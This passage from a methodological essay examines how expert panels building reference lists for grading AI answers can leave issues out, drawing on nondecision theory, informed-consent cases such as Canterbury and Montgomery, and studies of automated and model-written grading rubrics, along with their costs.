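A panel of experts can also omit an issue by deciding to leave it out or by never raising it. If the panel discusses who would enforce a rent cap and votes to leave the question off the list, anyone can inspect the votes. If the lawyer on the panel never proposes enforcement because the economists always dismiss legal points, the omission leaves no record. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that such a nondecision is invisible, but argued that researchers can still observe the unspoken grievance and the values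 and procedures that discourage people from voicing it. For a panel, this would mean asking each member privately what they had decided not to bring up.

Bachrach and Baratz's definition refers to "manipulating" values and procedures, which implies a purpose. But they also say that Springdale's leaders could sustain the bias "even if indirectly and unconsciously". Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept fails to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. The argument about agenda-cutting is much the same.

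The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) describes how such a bias might work among experts. In 1978 John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed to be regarded as more authoritative than Mercer, and he believed that cautious scientists also did better at getting research money. This is one participant's recollection, but the pressure he describes could arise without a conspiracy, because young scientists would only have to notice who got the grants.

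Experts may also omit an issue because the research on it doesn't exist. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines its title term as research that social movements or civic groups consider worthwhile but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. The paper argues that what goes unstudied tends to reflect the interests of privileged groups, because elites set the priorities of public and private funders. If nobody has studied what happens to tenants after a rent cap lapses, a panel that limits itself to well-supported considerations will leave the subject out in good faith.

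Professional standards can also leave issues out. In Louisiana, people living beside refineries took short air samples with cheap devices called buckets, often during a flare or an accident. According to activists, a 2001 sample from near one refinery contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. State officials rejected such comparisons because the legal limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year, while a bucket measured a few minutes. The officials were correct about the standard, but the residents wanted to know whether short peaks were making them ill, and they could not learn that from measurements designed to produce long-term averages. Shell's extensive monitoring in the town of Norco, which began in 2002, also concentrated on long-term averages.

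How a question is divided can also exclude an issue. American and Canadian regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time. Environmental groups replied that there were too many to assess individually, and wanted to restrict the whole class, except for any chemical shown to be essential and safe. A panel asked to rate 500 chemicals separately could agree on every one without considering that argument, because its list would have no item for the class as a whole.

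### What doctors tell patients

The law on informed consent is an unusually clear case of a profession losing the right to decide alone what people need to hear. Courts traditionally judged a doctor's silence about a risk by what other doctors would have disclosed. In Britain, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same. A patient trying to show that a doctor had left out something important therefore needed other doctors to agree.

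An American court rejected this approach in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with back pain, had spinal surgery without being told that it carried a risk of paralysis, which the surgeon later put at about 1%. He fell from his hospital bed the next day, became paralysed, and never fully recovered. The surgeon testified that mentioning the risk was not good practice because it might frighten patients away from an operation they needed. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant.

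The court doubted that the medical profession had any custom about disclosure. It worried that judges might mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of silence, and that doctors who testified might only be giving their own opinions. Similarly, when no doctor on a panel names a risk, a researcher can mistake their silence for agreement that the risk should be left out.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not routinely mention this risk to diabetic women because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small. She also believed that most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and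 he was born with severe disabilities. Lower courts in Scotland rejected Montgomery's claim, partly because expert witnesses supported the obstetrician's practice. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Doctors now have to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, as well as any risk they should know this particular patient would consider significant.

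If a panel of obstetricians in 1999 had listed what advice to a pregnant woman with diabetes must contain, they might well have left this risk out. An AI answer that never mentioned it would then have had perfect coverage. The obstetrician kept silent deliberately, which meets the strict definition's requirement of intent, even though she meant to protect her patients. The colleagues who regarded the practice as normal may have had no intent to hide anything and may just have been used to it.

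Roughly half of American states still use professional custom to judge what doctors must tell patients. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held, in *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board*, that professional judgment still determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives. The patient's point of view then determines which risks and benefits of those treatments the doctor must discuss.

### Why a threshold is still necessary

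A list need not include everything that somebody considers important. Without a threshold, leaving out the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, or that the moon landings were faked, would count as an omission. Journalists call the resulting problem false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 53% of them, the view that humans contribute to warming received roughly as much attention as the view that natural variation alone explains it. Scientists overwhelmingly supported the first view, so this coverage gave readers a false idea of the evidence.

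A low threshold is also easy to abuse. Frickel and colleagues cite historical work on industries that paid for contrarian research to create public controversy. If one dissenting expert were enough to put a claim on the reference list, a company could get its claim listed by funding such an expert.

But the threshold doesn't have to be a majority. Suppose a panel has 20 members, each with a 3% chance of naming a fringe claim and a 20% chance of naming a valid point that only specialists know. If a single mention is enough, the fringe claim gets onto the list 46% of the time. If two mentions are required, its chance falls to 12%, while the valid point still gets on 93% of the time. A majority rule would almost always exclude the fringe claim, but it would also exclude the valid point more than 99% of the time.

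These figures assume that the experts name items independently and that valid points have more supporters than fringe claims. When a valid point and a fringe claim each have two supporters, the panel can't distinguish them by counting and has to examine the evidence for each. The supporters of a minority item should therefore have to give a reason that the others can check. The tenants' lawyer can point to the wording of an ordinance that allows rents to rise between tenancies. Someone who thinks vaccines cause autism can point to studies too, but the other experts can explain what is wrong with them.

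### Publishing the minority items

A panel can keep a majority rule for its main list and publish the remaining items with the number of votes each received. In the earlier example of five housing experts, the chatbot's answer covered 67% of the majority's list, but only two of the five considerations that a minority named, or 40%. Reporting the second figure would show readers that some experts named considerations beyond the main list, without counting each one the answer missed as an error.

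The sea-level dispute suggests that the second figure has to appear next to the first. The IPCC stated its reservations, but readers could repeat the range without them. If a benchmark reports 67% in its main table and explains the minority items in an appendix, most people will quote only the 67%. Publishing the votes also helps prevent false balance, since readers can see that four experts named one item and only one named another.

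Publishing the votes works when a voting rule has removed a point, but not when everybody forgot the point or nobody dared to raise it, because then there are no votes to publish.

### Recording why the panel left something out

Panels can also briefly record why they rejected each item, whether because it was false, too minor, outside the question, or impossible to estimate. A false claim can stay off the list until somebody produces new evidence, but an item that lacked an agreed estimate should go back to the panel as soon as better research appears. The IPCC explained that the literature offered no basis for including rapid ice flow, so later authors knew what they needed to fix.

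A stated reason can also turn out to be a bad one. In *Montgomery*, the obstetrician justified not mentioning the risk by saying that most women would choose a caesarean if they knew about it, which showed how much the information would matter to them. If nine obstetricians had only voted against mentioning the risk, nobody reading the result could have noticed the flaw in that reasoning.

The main drawback of asking experts to explain why they left an item out is the time it takes, and a panel with hundreds of items could reasonably require explanations only for those that at least two members proposed. Experts may also give a more respectable reason than their real one. Someone who privately thinks that tenants complain too much can write that eviction is "outside the question". But other people can at least challenge that reason, which they couldn't do if the expert had only voted.

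### Asking critics and affected people

When a whole profession leaves out an issue, only people outside it are likely to notice. For example, the residents who sampled the air beside refineries knew when it smelled worst, even though they did not know more chemistry than the officials.

But people affected by a problem don't always challenge the experts. Sahra Gibbon, one of Frickel's co-authors, interviewed supporters, scientists and staff at a leading British breast cancer charity. Very few of the women who supported it thought it was their role to influence what the scientists studied, and some thought it would be wrong to try. Possible environmental causes of the disease continued to get little attention, although a smaller group of activists wanted more research on them. A researcher who had asked only the charity's supporters might have concluded that patients saw no gap in the research.

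The wording of the request may therefore matter a good deal. A patient who would hesitate to say what scientists should study can easily say what she wishes she had known before choosing a treatment. But she can't ask for a fact that nobody has told her. Canterbury could not have known to ask about paralysis. Experts could instead give patients a list that includes risks the experts would normally leave out, and ask which ones would have affected the patients' decisions. The experts would still judge whether each risk was real and how likely it was.

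Outside critics can also keep issues off the agenda. In another study that Frickel and colleagues describe, Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided. Some had given up certain kinds of animal research after threats against colleagues. Alcoholism researchers said they were reluctant to test whether some patients could learn to drink in moderation, because groups committed to lifelong abstinence considered the idea taboo. Critics and affected people should therefore be free to add considerations to the candidate pool, but not to veto those added by others.

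## What expert lists cost and what can replace them

Larger panels, second votes and written reasons all improve a reference list, but they take more of the experts' time, which is already its main cost. Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between better lists and more questions, or find a cheaper way to do part of the work.

### The price of one item

The clearest figures come from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI research assistants, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 65 minutes per criterion and 28 hours per question.

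Those hours covered reviewing and revising as well as writing the 2,593 sentences. One person proposed a question and a list, a second sent them back with comments until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. Nobody started from a model's draft. The contributors had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and worked on topics they knew, but they were not specialists recruited for each question. Practising lawyers or surgeons could easily cost more. At an assumed $100 an hour, each question would cost about $2,800.

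Rating is much quicker than writing. NOHARM's 100 cases needed 12,747 ratings, or about 127 per case. If a physician spends a minute on each, which is only a guess, the ratings for one case take just over two hours, and each option takes three minutes of physicians' time instead of 65. The comparison favors NOHARM because it leaves out the work of reviewing the cases and condensing the pool. Still, the difference in time helps explain why researchers like to have models propose items and experts rate them, even though the experts then never see a point that all the models missed.

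A list also gets cheaper per answer each time somebody reuses it. Suppose an expert needs half an hour to read an answer and write down what is missing. In 28 hours, the expert could read about 55 answers to the same question. Someone comparing three systems once would therefore save money by having experts read the answers. A list is cheaper for a benchmark that developers will run on hundreds of systems.

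### How many questions to test

A list can reveal omissions only in answers to the questions somebody chose to ask. If a share *p* of questions get answers with omissions, the chance that *n* random questions include at least one such question is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gives a panel's chance of finding a consideration. If *p* is 1%, 300 random questions have a 95% chance of including one. So if experts thoroughly check the answers to 300 random questions and find nothing missing, the true rate is probably below 1%.

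Expert lists for 300 questions would take about 8,300 hours at 28 hours per question, or $830,000 at the assumed rate. A benchmark of 101 randomly chosen questions would have only a 64% chance of including the omission.

Random sampling is a poor way to find omissions that occur on only one topic. Suppose one in 500 of the questions people ask a chatbot is about rent caps, and the chatbot leaves out eviction in half of its answers to them. Only one answer in 1,000 has the omission, so a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including such an answer, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 answers. If researchers ask only about rent caps, five questions have a 97% chance of revealing the problem.

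Some rare topics are much more dangerous than rent. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a finding by Rajkomar and colleagues that questions about suicide and self-harm make up less than 0.7% of the questions in medical benchmarks. A random sample of 300 questions would contain at most about two of these on average. A chatbot that left a crisis line out of a tenth of its answers on the subject would still have at least a four-in-five chance of passing.

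Wu and colleagues similarly argue that reviewing samples of AI advice cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. NOHARM examines each case in far more detail than an ordinary review would, but it is built on only 100 cases, so it can still miss a failure that occurs only with an unusual kind of patient.

Targeted sampling works when somebody can name the topic in advance. User complaints and suggestions from critics and affected people are sensible places to start. Targeted sampling is also better for rare but severe omissions, since one missing warning about a drug interaction may matter more than 50 missing remarks about cost.

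A rate from a targeted sample doesn't apply to questions in general, so researchers have to multiply it by the topic's share of all questions. In the rent example, half of one in 500 is one in 1,000. Targeted questions also test only the suspicions somebody already has, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on random questions, even though most will reveal nothing.

### Automated graders

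Once experts have written a list, a model can do most of the checking. Sharma and colleagues compared three automated graders with nine human experts on 303 reports. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 when graders could only mark a criterion as met or not met, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also award half credit. Short examples in the criteria raised agreement by one to four points. Having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered agreement on met-or-not verdicts to between 0.51 and 0.56.

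Automated checking is also very fast and cheap. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports several comparisons in which automated graders matched or beat non-expert human graders, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human comparison was a small pilot. The paper also found no consistent advantage in turning the marking scheme into a list of items, though this may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

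That result weakens the case for lists less than it seems to, because Dev and colleagues measured how close the graders came to experts' overall scores. A grader can give an essay the right score out of six without noticing a missing argument, so matching those scores doesn't show that a grader can find omissions.

Fox and colleagues tested this directly with notes of medical consultations. They corrected the notes against the transcripts until no important fact was missing, then made flawed copies by removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They tried eight versions of a grader that read a transcript and a note and looked for problems. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the grader gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

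They first measured how often a grader scored the flawed copy below the correct one, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 50%. The rate was 79% to 94% when the flawed copy had an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was missing a fact.

In practice nobody has a correct copy to compare against, so the grader must decide from one note whether to flag it. The table shows results for four graders. The first two answered an open question about the whole note, and the other two listed the transcript's facts before checking them.

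| Grader | Flags a note with an omission | Flags a correct note | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Best hand-written prompt, with eight worked examples | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| Lists facts and checks them in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |
| Lists, audits and checks facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |

The first grader is useless because it flags nearly a third of correct notes. The second raises few alarms but misses more than nine in ten omissions. Fox and colleagues also tried rewording the instructions and having software search for a better prompt, but neither made the open question work. They suggest that a grader can point to an invented fact in the text but has nothing to point to when a fact is missing.

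A list gives the grader something to look for. In the most expensive version, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and rates the importance of the rest. The grader then decides separately whether each fact is in the note, and raises an alarm if a critical one is missing. The reader can then see which fact is missing, while the cheaper one-call version gives only a score.

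The list accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a grader given the usual open question picked out the flawed copy 57.0% of the time. When Fox and colleagues gave it a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, it reached 63.4%. A grader that judged each fact separately reached 78.6%.

Overall coverage scores are poor at detecting omissions because one missing fact barely changes them. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same rate of false alarms, a coverage cut-off caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Coverage is useful for comparing systems, but checking whether an answer lacks a vital warning requires the verdict on that warning.

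A grader that misses most omissions can still save experts time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers have an omission, and Fox and colleagues' rates apply. For about $460, the one-call grader would flag 37 of those 100 answers and about 610 that have no omission. An expert who read only the flagged answers would find an omission in one of every 18, compared with one in 100 when reading at random. But the grader would miss the other 63 answers with omissions, so an unflagged answer may still be incomplete.

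The rates may also differ considerably in other settings. On 261 notes from commercial products, the one-call grader flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those that earlier reviewers had cleared. Fox and colleagues had to reset the grader's threshold before it was usable. Every method they tried with the main grading model also failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note, though such omissions may do the patient little harm.

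Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa went further and replaced the physicians who rate harm with a jury of five language models, including the one that had written the answers. The models scored 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, such as harm from wrong information or loss of privacy, and the study used the median score. The median limits the influence of an outlier, such as the model whose scores for social harm were about twice the average. It doesn't help when all five models overlook the same missing warning, which Fox and colleagues' results suggest is likely because the models had no case-specific list.

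### Why an expert's own answer is not a list

Having an expert write one good answer and treating everything in it as required is a very risky way to save money on a list for graders. Fox and colleagues found discrepancies in all 98 published reference notes. In the first collection they audited, they classed 345 of 1,030 discrepancies as critical. Some notes stated a doctor's guess as fact, such as one that recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

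A grader that relied on these notes would penalise an AI system for including a fact that the clinician forgot, and would miss the omission if the system left it out too. Experts who write an answer to help a reader leave things out for brevity as well as by mistake, whereas experts who write a list are at least trying to be complete, and others can check the list item by item.

For medical notes, a model can draft the list itself, because the transcript contains everything it needs. In a blind test, models recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, excluding three lists that failed a quality check. A list makes cheap grading possible, and when there is a complete source text, the list can be cheap too. But a resident's question about rent caps comes with no transcript, so a model writing the list has to think of eviction unprompted, which it already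 failed to do if it left eviction out of its answer.

### When models write the list

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how much worse models are at producing a complete set than at judging its members. They gave each model 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model judged the words one at a time in one test and listed all the words that fit in the other. Both tests were scored with F1, which gives coverage and precision equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. GPT-5.1, answering without reasoning first, scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing.

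Letting GPT-5.1 reason closed the gap, so newer systems that reason by default should do well on tasks like this. But reasoning helped less when no simple rule defined the set. Chen and colleagues also asked models to write tests that should accept every correct solution to a programming problem. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on this task from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its 0.96 for judging solutions, and did not improve GPT-5.1's score. Writing a reference list for a question about rent caps is more like writing these tests, since no rule determines which considerations belong on the list.

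A second model that reviews the list will not reliably find what it is missing. Chen and colleagues took 240 lists of synonyms and either added two wrong words or removed two correct ones, then asked models to correct the lists. Two smaller Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

With GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, the difference shrank to about 1.5 times, mostly because GPT-5.1 changed lists that needed no correction. To remove any doubt about which words belonged, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with words that fit a simple rule. GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the planted words and restored 63.6% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64.0% of the correct lists and added words to 54.4% of them. Its success rate therefore exceeded its false-alarm rate by 30 points for extra words and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9-point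 difference could be chance. On the synonym lists, it added words to complete lists more often than it restored missing words.

Review by models therefore tends to make a list shorter and cleaner without making it more complete. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't produce a complete list either. When Chen and colleagues pooled ten attempts by the same model, the pool contained at most 55% of the right items.

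There is a similar gap between lists by models and lists by people for real questions. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of AI answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer kept the ones they agreed on, usually four to six. Language models then tried to pick the better answer using either these criteria or ones they had written themselves.

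The seven models tested were right 47% to 60% of the time with their own criteria and 73% to 85% with the human criteria, a gain of 22 to 28 percentage points for each model. Model-written lists recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Writing more lists did not help, but using even a small part of a human list did. Gemini 3 Flash was right 58.0% of the time with its own criteria and 75.4% with two human criteria picked at random.

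The criteria missing from the model's lists were often the ones an expert would consider most important. One user asked for a program that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human list required the answer to say that this was unrealistic and specify which queries the program would handle. The model's list required a particular software library but included nothing about whether the request was realistic, so the model chose an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. Another user asked what $120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human list required the answer to point out the missing rate, while the model's list covered only the arithmetic.

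These results probably exaggerate the gap on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs that tend to mislead graders, such as those where the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Their reviewer also removed criteria that only one annotator had named, so some of the models' extra items may have been sensible points that the reviewer had discarded.

Skalnes and colleagues asked whether an answer that improves when judged by a model's list also improves when judged by an expert's. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had three models write lists for the same questions. They then had GPT-5.6-Terra edit each answer until it met, or failed, every item on one list, and counted how many verdicts changed on the other.

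Changing an answer so that it failed a model-written list also made it fail 55% to 70% of the expert criteria it had previously met. When an answer was changed to pass the list, there was almost no effect on the expert criteria it had failed, except with the list written by Claude Opus 5, which produced a clear gain of 11%. The model-written lists were therefore useful for detecting that an answer had become worse, but poor targets for improving one.

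This matters a great deal for omissions because answers mostly fail criteria by leaving things out. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to meet one failed criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the model-written criteria made no difference to the answers' results on the expert list. When they edited answers to fail criteria the answers had met, the share was 47% to 57%. The two lists tend to agree on points already in the answer and disagree on what is missing. A developer who adds everything on the model's list could produce a longer answer that still lacks most of what the experts wanted.

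Two experts' lists might show some of the same pattern, since experts often name different things. Skalnes and colleagues had only one expert list per question, so they could not tell how much of the gap is specific to models. The experiment is well worth repeating with a second expert's list in place of the model's.

### Lists from survey articles

Another way to save money is to use what experts have already written for another purpose. ResearchQA draws its lists from survey articles, in which researchers summarise the work on a subject. Researchers who write a good survey spend months deciding which findings, disagreements and limitations matter, and models are good at extracting points from an existing text.

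The approach suits scholarly questions because surveys are written to answer them. A survey on rent control would include the economist's points about construction and repairs, and probably evidence about evictions. It is unlikely to mention the city's ordinance or where a tenant can get help. It also can't cover anything that happened after publication, and it reflects the interests of its authors, who are in effect a small panel that nobody selected for the purpose.

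Researchers also need to decide how closely an answer should resemble the survey. Sharma and colleagues criticise ReportBench, which compares AI reports with published surveys, for rewarding reports that replicate the survey. An answer can be excellent without citing the same papers or dividing the subject the same way. Survey points are therefore better used as candidates for an expert panel to rate than as a finished list. The rating would take only a few minutes per question.

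### Dividing the work

The evidence supports having experts decide what belongs in an answer and having models do the searching, sorting and checking. Experts can list their points first. Models can then search surveys and official documents for more candidates and merge equivalent entries before the experts vote on the pool.

Models should not decide whether their own suggestions are better than the experts'. Dev and colleagues list self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own output, among the biases of models that grade text. If a model merges the pool, a person should check that it has not replaced an expert's precise point with its own vaguer one. For example, it might replace the lawyer's "evictions to raise the rent" with "effects on tenants".

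Models can help sort items by importance if experts define the levels. Fox and colleagues found that two models grading the importance of medical facts without written definitions agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With definitions, a different pair of models grading different facts reached 0.66, so the definitions may not explain the whole difference.

For a rough estimate of what this division saves, suppose five experts each spend half an hour listing points for a question, then a minute on each of 40 items in the pool. That is just under six hours per question, compared with 28 for ResearchRubrics. A hundred questions take about 580 hours, or $58,000 at $100 an hour. Testing 20 systems then produces 2,000 answers and 80,000 checks. People who spent a minute on each check would need more than 1,300 hours. In Fox and colleagues' study, a simpler grader that listed about 39 facts and checked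 each one cost 9 cents per note. At that rate, automated checks of the 2,000 answers would cost less than $200.

Some of the savings should pay for experts to recheck a few hundred of the grader's verdicts, including points it marked as present. If they checked only the points marked as missing, they would not catch errors such as a passing remark wrongly accepted as a discussion of eviction. Experts should also read some answers without the list, because only then can they find a consideration that the panel, the models and the surveys all missed. Before anyone publicly claims that a particular answer omits something, an expert should read that answer in full.

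If there is no money for any of this, a few expert criteria are still much better than none. In Zhang and colleagues' test, two human criteria helped a grader more than a full list of its own. In ten minutes, a tenants' lawyer could write down "evictions" and "legal power to impose a cap", and a model could check thousands of answers for both.
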